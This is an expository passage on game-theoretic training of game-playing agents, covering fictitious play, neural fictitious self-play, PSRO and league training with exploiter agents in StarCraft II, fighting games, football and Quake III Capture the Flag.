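Under fictitious play, a trick has to work on average against all past opponents. The feint from the previous section, with its cost k and gain g, remains worthwhile until the share of all past defenders who responded to it falls below k/g, even if the latest defender has learned to stay put. A new trick that fools only the latest defender gains almost nothing, because that defender is one of hundreds.

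A player trained against all past opponents also keeps exploiting old mistakes long after the opponent has corrected them. Suppose a caller has called 60% of bets over 1,000 rounds and then starts calling every bet. The bettor keeps bluffing with every weak hand for about 200 more rounds, although each bluff now loses 2 and checking would lose only 1. This delay slows the players' movement around the cycle, but it can also leave the newest policy badly suited to the current opponent.

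A rare but strong counter-strategy has little influence for the same reason. Suppose a trick scores 0.1 more per game than safe play against 999 past opponents but 1 less against the thousandth, which has found the counter-strategy. The trick is still the best response by a wide margin, and the learner won't give it up until the counter-strategy has entered the record about 100 times. Robinson's theorem implies that the opponent will keep finding the counter-strategy for as long as it improves its results, but in a large game each of those hundred rounds may be a training run that takes a lot of compute.

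### Averaging in longer games

For decades, fictitious play had few large-scale applications. The textbook version treats a whole plan for the game as a single choice, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations a player could face. In *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015) showed how to run the same process on policies that choose one move at a time.

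The difficulty is in the averaging. Suppose an agent has two old policies for a poker game with two betting rounds. The aggressive policy bluffs in the first round with 90% of weak hands and, if called, always bluffs again. The cautious policy bluffs with 10% of weak hands and never bluffs again. Averaging the second-round probabilities gives a 50% chance of a second bluff. But nine out of ten first-round bluffs come from the aggressive policy, so an agent that drew one of the two policies before each hand would bluff again 90% of the time. The correct average weights each policy by how often its own moves lead to the situation:

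average(s, a) ∝ w₁ · x₁(s) · π₁(s, a) + w₂ · x₂(s) · π₂(s, a),

where w is a policy's share of the record and x(s) is the probability that its own earlier moves allow situation s to arise.

Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in Leduc poker, with five runs of 400,000 rounds each. Simple averaging in each situation gave noisy results, while the weighted version reliably came much closer to equilibrium.

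Because their exact method still had to visit every state of the game in every round, they also introduced fictitious self-play, which estimates both steps from sampled games. Reinforcement learning finds an approximate best response, and supervised learning (training a model to imitate recorded examples) estimates the average. The exact method was better in ordinary six-card Leduc poker, but with 60 cards it learned more slowly than the sampled method. They also tested a game equivalent to the last betting round of Texas hold'em, with realistic beliefs about each player's cards. There, the sampled method reached an exploitability (the sum of both players' losses) of 0.11 in 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300 seconds.

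A year later, Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the tables with neural networks. Each agent in neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) has two networks and two memories:

- A best-response network learns from a memory of recent games against the other agents.
- An average-policy network learns to imitate the agent's own past best responses. Its memory uses reservoir sampling, which gives every past move the same chance of being kept, however old it is.

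If the agents always played their average policies, they would never produce new best responses to imitate. So before each game, an agent chooses its best-response network with probability 0.1 and its average-policy network otherwise.

In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the reservoir with a memory of only recent behaviour, training diverged, which is direct evidence that the older record matters. They also trained DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method, in self-play and had a second network estimate its average behaviour without influencing the games. Neither DQN's latest policy nor its average approached equilibrium. They explain that DQN agents met only each other's latest policies, so their experience covered a narrow and quickly changing set of situations. Agents therefore seem to need to train against the average policy, rather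 than only computing it after a naive self-play run.

The researchers then trained NFSP on two-player limit Texas hold'em without giving it any poker knowledge beyond the rules, and played it against the three best programs from a 2014 competition. It lost narrowly to all three, by 14, 17 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and expert humans win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games.

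However, the version that played these matches always took the average policy's most probable action. Against the one program that faced both, this version lost about 20, while the average policy lost about 50. In the bluffing game, the same change would turn a bettor who bluffs 36% of the time into one who never bluffs, which is as exploitable as a bettor can be. The better result in hold'em therefore does not show that the altered policy was harder to exploit.

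### Racing and boxing with fictitious play

Recent work has extended the method to continuous actions, such as steering angles. A typical learned policy here produces variations on a single action, but the average of many past policies may contain several different ones. For example, if half of a driver's past policies overtake on the left and half on the right, their average should overtake on each side half the time, not steer down the middle.

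*DiffFP* (Karthikeyan and Pant, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into an action and so can represent both ways of overtaking. It trains the model as a best response to the opponent's average strategy and updates that average with Brown's formula. In simulated racing and pursuit-style games, Karthikeyan and Pant report convergence up to three times as fast as standard reinforcement learning and success rates up to 30 times as high. A well-tuned regularized method would be a stronger baseline.

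*RoboStriker* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied neural fictitious self-play to boxing between humanoid robots with 29 controllable joints. Robots that explored raw joint movements mostly fell over, so the researchers recorded professional boxers, trained a controller to reproduce their movements, and compressed these into a small set of control signals. The robots first practised hitting a stationary opponent. Two learning agents then fought each other, choosing among the compressed movements, and the researchers transferred the resulting policies to real Unitree G1 robots.

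Yin and colleagues claim that the process approximates a Nash equilibrium if each best response is good enough. But the equilibrium is only for the game in which both boxers choose from the learned movements. A boxer that used some other punch or feint could still beat an agent that has no weakness against the learned movements.

### Choosing how much each past opponent counts

Fictitious play weights all past opponents equally, but a training method can use any other weighting. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) turned this observation into a general algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO).

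1. Start with one policy per player, usually random play.
2. Play every policy against every opposing policy and record the average payoffs in a matrix.
3. Use the matrix to choose a mixture of each player's policies.
4. Train a new policy for each player by reinforcement learning, as a best response to the other player's mixture.
5. Add the new policies to the matrix and return to step 2.

Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the endless sequence of best responses, each trained only to beat the one before it. Weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play. If step 3 computes a Nash equilibrium of the matrix, the result is double oracle, an earlier algorithm.

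The bluffing game shows how much the weights can matter. Training again starts with a bettor who always bluffs and a caller who always folds. The caller's best response is to call every bet. Calling beats folding against the only bettor in the matrix, so it gets all the weight, and the bettor responds by never bluffing. The matrix now holds the four payoffs from the table in the first section, so its equilibrium is that of the full game. Double oracle solves the game exactly after adding two policies, whereas fictitious play was still slightly off after 1,000 rounds. Double oracle also gives a strong counter-strategy a large weight as soon as it enters the matrix, however rare it is.

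Weighting opponents by the current equilibrium removes any policy with zero weight from training. Lanctot and colleagues warn that in larger games, the new policies may then handle badly any situation that the equilibrium never reaches. They compromise by giving every past policy at least a small probability. Prioritized fictitious self-play, another solution that became part of league training, picks past opponents according to how hard they are to beat.

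The same researchers measured how much agents come to depend on their training partners. They trained pairs of agents together in small grid worlds, repeated the training with different random seeds, and then paired agents from different runs. In laser tag, an agent sees only part of the map and scores a point by hitting another agent twice with a beam. The pairs' combined scores were as follows:

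| Laser tag map | With the training partner | With a partner from another run | Loss | Loss after PSRO-style training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small 2 | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 5.5% |
| Small 3 | 23.1 | 9.1 | 63% | 8.2% |
| Small 4 | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 15% |

The agents that had not trained together had learned the same game in the same way, so the loss most likely came from their having trained with different partners. In two other games, where agents collected apples or walked to a destination, changing partners made almost no difference, probably because the agents barely needed to respond to each other. The last column comes from a faster approximation of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies in parallel.

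The experiment is good evidence that agents overfit to their partners, but it doesn't directly measure exploitability. The score is the sum of both agents' points, so a low score may mean only that two agents that hadn't trained together rarely found each other.

Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO with NFSP in Leduc poker. PSRO improved faster at first, but NFSP ended up less exploitable, perhaps because it averages moves deep in the game while PSRO only mixes complete policies. However, PSRO won more against fixed, weaker opponents. Its policies had trained to find flaws in particular mixtures of opponents and could respond to them during a game.

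### Slow progress and wasted games

Fictitious play converges slowly. In the bluffing game, the average bluffing rate peaks at 0.46 in round 97 and again at 0.37 in round 958, so ten times as many rounds reduce the error only about threefold. This matches a long-standing conjecture, cited by Heinrich and colleagues, that the error generally shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The strongest form of the conjecture has turned out to be false.

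Defenders can answer that later rounds need less training. Suppose a policy's payoff against the average opponent is ε below that of a best response. If that average then moves by a fraction α, the policy falls short by at most ε + α(R − ε), where R is the range of possible payoffs. By round 1,000, α is 1/1,000, so the previous best response is still nearly optimal and the learner can start from it.

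PSRO often doesn't benefit from this, because in its basic form each new policy has to learn to play from scratch. Karthikeyan and Pant add that on a limited budget developers cut this training short, which fills the collection with half-trained opponents. The payoff matrix also takes a lot of computation to fill in, since its size grows with the square of the number of policies per player. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) both aim to make PSRO more efficient.

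Training equally against all past opponents may waste games on those the agent already beats. After 1,000 rounds, only one training game in a thousand is against the newest opponent. Weighting difficult opponents more heavily helps, but dropping the easy ones completely is risky, because a network that stops training on old situations can diverge, as the NFSP run did.

Rudolph and colleagues found that regularized self-play was usually less exploitable than NFSP and PSRO, and this result is harder to answer. Fictitious play still has a theoretical advantage, because its average strategy approaches the Nash equilibrium itself without a regularization penalty that has to be reduced on schedule. But this guarantee requires best responses that become nearly exact over time, which reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee in a large game. For a developer with a limited budget who wants one agent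 that is hard to exploit, the evidence so far favours regularization.

### Where the averages never settle

Outside zero-sum games, even exact best responses may not be enough. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) gives an example in which two players each name a number from 1 to 3. The first player scores 1 if the numbers match. The second player scores 1 for naming the number just below the first player's, with 3 counting as just below 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number with equal probability.

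Suppose both players start by naming 1. The first player scores and stays at 1, while the second eventually moves to 3. The first player follows to 3, the second moves on to 2, and so on around the circle. Each move takes longer than the last, because the opponent's recent choices have to outweigh a longer record of earlier ones. In the long run, each stretch without a change is about 1.47 times as long as the one before it. The stretches grow as fast as the record, so the averages never settle.

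Robinson's theorem rules this out in two-player zero-sum games such as poker. Shapley suggests that the method fails only in games that combine coordination and competition, and failure requires at least three strategies per player. The lecture notes *Fictitious Play* (2025) list other classes of games in which the averages converge, including potential games, where a single shared function captures every player's incentives. Failing to converge isn't always bad for the players. In Shapley's cycle one of them scores in every round, while at equilibrium a third of rounds end with neither scoring.

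## The case for dedicated exploiter agents

Under fictitious play, a trick that beats only the current agent is rarely worth learning, so the agent's weakness to it can go unnoticed. League training has exploiter agents search for such tricks, and the main agent then plays against frozen copies of them.

DeepMind developed the method for AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and fight until one has lost all its buildings. Each controls one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg) with different units, and sees enemy units only when they are near its own. The game has many non-transitive strategies. A rush, an early attack at the expense of long-term growth, may beat a player who invests heavily in the economy and lose to one who builds defences first.

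### Three kinds of agent

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's league. Every agent started as a copy of a network trained to imitate human players in 971,000 recorded games. Twelve agents then trained at the same time by reinforcement learning: one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for each of the game's three races. The system periodically added a frozen copy of an agent to the league as a new player.

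| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% PFSP against all past players; 15% PFSP against forgotten players and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their older copies while the current ones are too strong | All past players, chosen by PFSP |
| When a copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
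| Reset to the human-imitating policy | Never | Every time a copy joins | 25% of the times a copy joins |

PFSP stands for prioritized fictitious self-play. "Forgotten" players are old copies of main agents that the current main agent can no longer beat. If there are no forgotten players or strong past exploiters, the 15% goes to self-play.

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Resetting an exploiter stops it from refining one trick indefinitely and gives it a chance to find another. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) worked out from the published figures that AlphaStar's main exploiters reset about once a day and its league exploiters about every two days. After 44 days, the league had produced almost 900 players.

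### Giving the hardest opponents the most games

PFSP starts from the learner's estimated win rate x against each past player. It gives each player a weight f(x) and draws the next opponent with probability

f(x) / (sum of f over all candidates).

By default, AlphaStar weighted each opponent by f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where x is the learner's probability of beating that opponent. A larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, it used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength, because an agent learns little from losing every game. With three past players and p = 2, the games divide as follows:

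| Learner's win rate against the player | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 76% | 21% |

In the (1 − x)² column, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.07.

Weighting each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent, addresses the problem of the rare counter-strategy from the previous section. Suppose an agent wins 90% of its games against 999 past players and 10% against one exploiter. Equal weights give the exploiter one game in a thousand, whereas (1 − x)² gives it 7.5% of games. If the agent beats the other 999 players 99% of the time, the exploiter's share rises to 89%.

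An agent plays no training games against an opponent it always beats, so it may forget how to beat that opponent. AlphaStar's developers guarded against this by running separate evaluation games to keep the win rates up to date. When an agent began losing to an old opponent again, that opponent was given more weight in the selection of training games.

### Why exploiters need a different goal

Equal weighting trains an agent to maximize its average result. Vinyals and colleagues describe PFSP as a smooth approximation to maximizing its worst result, and the bluffing game shows why the difference matters.

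Suppose the main agent is the bettor and faces two exploiters, one that always folds and one that always calls. Each is easy to exploit on its own, but the bettor must use a single bluffing rate b against both. It earns b against the exploiter that folds and (1 − b)/2 against the one that calls. Its worse result is highest at b = 1/3, the equilibrium rate. A bettor trained against the average of the two would face a calling rate of 1/2 and learn to bluff with every weak hand.

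The main agent can therefore learn unexploitable play from two very exploitable opponents, provided it has to do well against whichever one is harder for it. PFSP only approximates this, because it still gives some weight to easier opponents.

In StarCraft, a rush that beats the current main agent in eight games out of ten but loses to most other players is useless to a main agent, because an agent that adopted it would do badly against everyone else. Training does reward a main exploiter for finding such a rush. Once a copy of the exploiter joins the league, the main agent gains from learning to counter the rush, without needing to adopt it. DeepMind's announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, without trying to beat every possible opponent themselves.

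### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in shorter runs of 10 billion steps, with one race on one map. They measured the main agents' Elo rating against a fixed set of test opponents. They also measured relative population performance, which is how often one league beats another when each plays its best mixture of agents.

| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
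|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, but the Elo figures probably overstate the benefit somewhat. The test opponents included 20 league exploiters and 20 main agents from the full AlphaStar run, alongside agents trained on 17 hand-picked strategies, so a main agent that had trained with league exploiters had practised for this kind of test. Adding exploiters also means training more agents. If the limit of 10 billion steps applied to each agent separately, the larger leagues used more computation in total, which may explain some of their advantage.

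A second set of runs used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. For these runs, the researchers also measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1540 | 71% |
| Self-play only | 1519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1273 | 70% |
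| Fictitious self-play | 1143 | 69% |

Agents trained by self-play alone could usually no longer win even half their games against at least one of their past versions. A developer looking only at Elo would hardly have noticed, because their rating was within 21 points of the best. Training only against past players prevented this problem but made agents much weaker. Mixing the two methods avoided both problems, which explains why AlphaStar's main agents kept so much self-play.

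This result also matters for the argument over regularized self-play. AlphaStar's agents were penalized for moving away from the human-imitating policy, and the self-play run appears to have kept this penalty, since the standard setup with the same rating of 1540 included it. If so, regularization toward a human reference did not stop the forgetting. The penalty's strength may have been wrong for preventing forgetting, because the developers chose it to preserve human strategies rather than to damp cycles.

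Games within the finished league suggest that the division of labour worked as intended. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of this gap arises because the league contained many more exploiters than main agents. At the reported training speed, the three main agents would have left roughly 285 copies among the 900 or so players, so trios with an exploiter outnumbered the others by about 30 to 1. Even so, a trio with an exploiter was several hundred times as likely to form a cycle, because the exploiters had learned narrow tricks while newer main agents simply beat older ones.

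### Results against people

AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on StarCraft's official online ladder with all three races. It played anonymously against opponents the matchmaking system chose. Vinyals and colleagues note that these conditions don't directly measure how exploitable the agent is under repeated play. An opponent who met it once, without knowing what it was, had little chance to find a weakness and exploit it in a later game.

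There is some evidence that such weaknesses existed. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost to an earlier version, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot weaknesses. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) found published replays in which strong players easily beat AlphaStar with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, where a player builds defensive cannons next to the enemy base early in the game. They attribute these losses to poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely sent units to find out what its opponent was building.

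The cannon rush is an awkward example for DeepMind because it was one of the 17 hand-picked strategies in the robustness test, where the main agents had improved steadily. An agent can evidently get better at beating a trained version of a strategy and still lose to human players who use it.

### Why exploiters stop finding weaknesses

AlphaStar's main exploiters did worse as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. It could also mean that finding weaknesses was getting harder, because a main exploiter had about a day to turn a human-like policy into one that could beat an agent that had trained for weeks. Han and colleagues noticed that the main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents later in training, and argued that the computation would have been better spent elsewhere.

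One way to decide between these explanations is to improve the exploiters' search and see whether they find anything. Huang and colleagues, at Tencent, did this in a system called ROA-Star. They first rebuilt AlphaStar's league on a smaller scale and saw its exploiters gradually lose their ability to beat the main agent. They then gave most exploiters a particular strategy to follow, taken from a set of 193 human build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units). At each reset, the system chose one of three kinds of exploiter:

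- Half the time, the exploiter started from the human-imitating policy and practised a build order that the main agent executed badly. These exploiters looked for strategies that the main agent didn't know.
- In 30% of cases, it started from the current main agent and practised one of that agent's most successful build orders. These looked for flaws in how the main agent handled its units.
- In the remaining 20%, it trained freely, as in AlphaStar.

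Exploiters in the first group earned a reward for each correct item until their first mistake, and an extra training signal pushed them toward the item they should have built. The researchers tried this on six rarely used build orders. With AlphaStar's reward, which scores overall similarity to the target, an exploiter never learned to complete any of them in the time available. With the new training, it built the last item correctly in 50% to 80% of the games in which it reached that item. AlphaStar's exploiters may have missed some weaknesses because they could not carry out the strategies that would have revealed them.

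Huang and colleagues trained several versions of the league for five days, then played their main agents against each other and recorded each agent's worst win rate. It was 6% for the rebuilt AlphaStar, 12% when exploiters followed randomly chosen build orders, and 21% with the exploiters described above. The complete system reached 50%, but it also included a reward for scouting and a network that predicted the opponent's hidden strategy, so better exploiters account for only part of the improvement.

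The worst-case gap was even larger in a ten-day comparison against every player in both leagues. The rebuilt AlphaStar won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its hardest opponent, while ROA-Star won 84% and 44%. The test pool included exploiters that ROA-Star had trained against and AlphaStar had never met. Still, a 1% win rate means that another league had produced an almost certain way to beat AlphaStar, which its own exploiters had not prepared it for. The decline of those exploiters is therefore hard to read as proof of robustness.

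Unlike AlphaStar, ROA-Star was also tested in repeated games against the same opponents. Three professionals each played it 20 times, in two sessions a week apart, and could study replays between games. Two of the three had chosen to be paid more for a win than for a loss. The agent won 12–8 against one professional and drew 10–10 with the other two. Huang and colleagues conclude that nobody found a strategy that could beat it consistently, but its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It had won a best-of-five match against each of them at the start, so it won at most 7 of the last 15 games in each of the two drawn series. The professionals had apparently found some weaknesses.

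### What exploiters cost

Nine of AlphaStar's twelve agents were exploiters with the same hardware as the main agents, so three quarters of the computation went into opponents that nobody intended to deploy. When Han and colleagues rebuilt the league with far less computation, the main agent in several attempts settled within days on one of two early attacks. Their training system processed data at about a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed, and their league had only Zerg players, with one main agent and four exploiters.

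They attribute the failure to limited training time. Training each exploiter for as many steps as AlphaStar did would have taken more than ten days per reset. Exploiters trained for fewer steps were too weak to threaten a main agent that never reset, and the gap widened over time.

Their own agent, TStarBot-X, used new kinds of exploiter. Some started from networks fine-tuned on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy. Others continued from an earlier exploiter that still won 20% to 50% of its games against the main agent, so that a promising trick could develop over several rounds. The researchers also tried always continuing from the most successful exploiter, but this risked filling the league with strong players that all used the same trick, which disrupted the main agent's training. After 57 days, TStarBot-X won 35 of 36 games against four players ranked Master or Grandmaster,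 the two highest levels on the ladder. The exploiters alone don't explain this result, because the developers had also written rules for a few critical decisions and added a new penalty.

Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, speed up exploiters by using information from the agent they attack. The main agent is frozen while an exploiter trains against it, and its network already estimates how good each position is for the main agent itself. The exploiter's reward for a move becomes

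R − αγ · max Q(s′, a′),

where R is the ordinary reward, s′ is the position after the move, and max Q is the value the main agent expects from its best reply a′. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count slightly less, and α is small (0.01 in the main experiment). The exploiter therefore gets immediate feedback when it puts its opponent in trouble and doesn't have to wait for the end of the game.

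The researchers tested the method in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. In about 100 hours, the new league produced 16 exploiters that beat the current main agent at least 85% of the time, compared with 13 in the ordinary league. The new league's best main agent won 80% of 1,000 duels against the ordinary league's best. Three extra exploiters alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the exploiters' tricks may also have been more useful to train against. A possible drawback is that the extra reward steers exploiters toward positions that the main agent already considers bad. Many blind spots are positions that an agent wrongly considers good, and the extra reward steers exploiters away from those.

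Football simulations show a reason not to rely on fixed opponents and another way to reduce the computation spent on exploiters. In *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a team first trained against the game's built-in bot. It learned to send all its players forward, which repeatedly caught the bot's players offside, and it gave up defending. This strategy is exploitative because it depends on a fault in the bot and leaves the team vulnerable to other opponents. It persisted even when the researchers kept the bot in a growing pool of opponents, because any policy that began to defend properly started losing to the bot again. They removed the bot and later trained a league with a main agent and exploiters, leaving out league exploiters to save computation. Each generation still took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate,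 and new exploiters kept finding ways to beat the latest main agent.

Several recent systems use leagues without exploiters. The racing agents in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained mostly against their own past versions and otherwise against 20 fixed policies. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) applies PFSP to snapshots of the learner and one strong existing agent, alongside games against scripted bots. Such leagues need much less compute, but none of their agents is trained specifically to find the learner's weaknesses.

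### Attacking the finished agent

The most direct test of league training is to freeze the finished agent and train a new exploiter against it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this test for several methods in the fighting game Street Fighter, with the exploiter trained by PPO until it stopped improving. League training and PSRO made agents more robust than the simpler methods did. But the exploiter learned to beat every agent more than half the time, and its success rate against the league-trained agent was 94%. None of the methods came close to a Nash equilibrium.

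That is a poor result for a method designed to remove weaknesses, although it doesn't show how AlphaStar would have fared with far more training. A league patches the weaknesses its exploiters find during training. In a large game, many others may remain, and a new attacker only has to find one. Repeated rounds of attack and repair in Go have run into the same problem.

### One network in place of a league

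Another objection is that a league's strength lies in its mixture of players, while developers deploy only one. The 62% figure for AlphaStar's full league, for example, assumes that any of its agents can be chosen, but on the ladder DeepMind used a single network for each race.

In principle this doesn't have to matter, because a single network can play a mixture by choosing its moves at random, like the bettor who bluffs a third of the time. The ablations also show that exploiters raised the main agents' own rating by 284 points. Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture of the league's players at different stages of training and found that it put most of its weight on recent players, so older ones added little, at least against opponents from the same league.

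But the deployed networks may have played less varied strategies than the league did. Han and colleagues counted the units in AlphaStar's published games and found that its Zerg agent built only four types of unit across all its games against other Zerg players. A narrow style isn't necessarily exploitable, since equilibrium play may use only a few of the available strategies, but an opponent who meets the agent repeatedly has less to prepare for. DeepMind could have deployed several main agents from different stages of training and switched between them, but it did not report testing this.

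### How much the human data contributed

In another set of short runs without exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues varied how AlphaStar used human games.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning starting from imitation | 1020 |
| With a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1400 |
| With rewards for following human build orders as well | 1540 |

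Without human data, the agent was weaker than the game's "Very Easy" bot, which scored 418. Adding the penalty raised the rating by 380 points, more than adding both kinds of exploiter did. These gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts, and a longer run might have relied less on human examples. But the exploiters also depended on the human data, because each reset returned them to the human-imitating policy. Han and colleagues found that exploiters that reset to a weaker imitation policy may never catch up.

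TStarBot-X gives further evidence that the learning rule matters as much as the opponents. In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters clearly improved the main agents but only slightly improved the league as a whole. The main agents and the league both improved substantially when Han and colleagues added a penalty that kept each agent close to its own copy from about 12 hours earlier. This is a slower version of the penalty in magnetic mirror descent, the regularized learning rule discussed earlier.

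AlphaStar used both exploiters and regularization, so it is not evidence that exploiters work better. The Generals.io agent later managed without exploiters or human games, though in a simpler strategy game. The *For Honor* experiments are better evidence that exploiters can help by themselves, because Bairamian and colleagues used no human data and changing only the exploiters' reward had a large effect on the main agent. However, their agents chose among 36 actions, compared with about 10^26 in StarCraft, where an exploiter trained from scratch has little chance of finding a strategy that the main agent would need to counter.

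## The case for a varied population

Exploiters bring variety to a league because they are trained to find weaknesses. A developer can also train many ordinary agents in parallel and let them play each other, hoping they will develop different styles. An agent that has to do well against all of them can't rely on one opponent's habits.

### Copying winners and varying opponents

People often use the name "population-based training" for two separate ideas. One is a tuning method in which many agents train with different settings, such as learning rates, and the weaker ones periodically copy the stronger ones and slightly change the copied settings. The other is training each agent against many different opponents. A developer could use either without the other, for example by tuning a population of agents that only play themselves, or by training one agent against a hundred opponents with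 no copying.

Copying winners tends to reduce variety. Suppose one agent in thirty has the only counter to a popular trick but loses to every agent that doesn't use it. Its rating is low, so at the next comparison it copies a stronger agent and the counter disappears. The trick is then safe to use again, though it has not improved. AlphaStar avoided this problem because its exploiters did not have to match the main agents' ratings to stay in the league.

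Chance alone also narrows a population. If 30 agents copied each other at random, all of them would descend from a single original agent after about 840 copies on average, and copying winners more often speeds this up. The copies become different as they keep learning separately, but they all start from the same habits.

### Capture the Flag

The best-known use of both ideas together is FTW ("For The Win"), DeepMind's agent for a version of the video game Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes the agent. In the game, two teams of two players try to carry each other's flag back to their own base. Players can tag opponents to send them back to base. Games last five minutes, each on a randomly chosen map. The agents received only the pixels on the screen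 and the game's points.

Thirty agents trained in parallel for about 450,000 games each. For each game, the system picked one agent at random and then chose its teammate and opponents with a weight of

exp(−(p − ½)² / (2σ²)), with σ = 1/6,

where p is the first agent's estimated chance of beating the other. An agent that it beats half the time gets a weight of 1, and one that it beats five times in six gets only 0.14. AlphaStar's PFSP usually favoured the hardest opponents, whereas this rule favoured equals.

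Between games, the system compared pairs of agents by their estimated chance of winning, with a threshold of 70%. A losing agent copied the winner's network and settings, and each inherited value then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down. The settings included 13 reward weights for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, so agents could have different goals. But with so few changes, about half of all copies would keep all 13 of the winner's weights. Jaderberg and colleagues list difficulty maintaining diversity as a limitation of their method.

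In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, a team of two of the agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. Agents trained by self-play did much worse. They learned nothing when rewarded only for winning or losing, and with Quake's standard points as rewards they levelled off below the level of the strong human players.

Jaderberg and colleagues also tested how well teams of two collected flags when there were no opponents:

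| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake's standard points | 9 |
| Population with the same points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 23 |
| Full FTW agent, with a network that works on two timescales | 37 |
| Scripted bots | 14 |

The increase from 9 to 14 is this test's closest measure of the effect of varied partners, but it doesn't isolate that effect, because the population version also copied winners and tuned settings such as the learning rate, which the self-play version could not do. The larger gains came from evolving the rewards and changing the network. Nobody was trying to stop the agents, so the test measures navigation and teamwork, not resistance to exploitation.

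Two professional games testers learned to exploit a fixed pair of agents by playing against them as a team on one complicated map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and planned their own captures to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, they found no reliable strategy and won only 25% of games. The agents therefore had a weakness that training with 30 partners had not removed, and changing the map seems to have kept the testers from exploiting it.

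### Ratings, cycles and the spinning top

Varied opponents matter only to the extent that a game is non-transitive. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues prove in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) that the results between any set of agents split into two parts. In the transitive part, each agent has a rating and the difference between two ratings gives the result. In the cyclic part, every agent's wins and losses cancel out across all opponents.

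In an example with three agents, A beats B by 0.5 points per game, B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. Averaging each agent's results, including a zero against itself, gives ratings of 0.1 for A, 0 for B and −0.1 for C.

| Match | Actual lead | Due to ratings | Due to the cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B against C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C against A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

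The results among these agents are mostly cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, with a small difference in skill added. If the cyclic part (the last column) were zero, an agent could train against any opponent, because whatever helped against one would help equally against the others. Because of the cycle, an agent that trains only against B learns to play like A and loses to C.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the cyclic part is largest at middling skill. They picture a game as a spinning top, with skill as its height and the number of competing styles as its width. The top is narrow at both ends because few strategies beat nearly everything and few lose to nearly everything. In between, there are many ways to be fairly good, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

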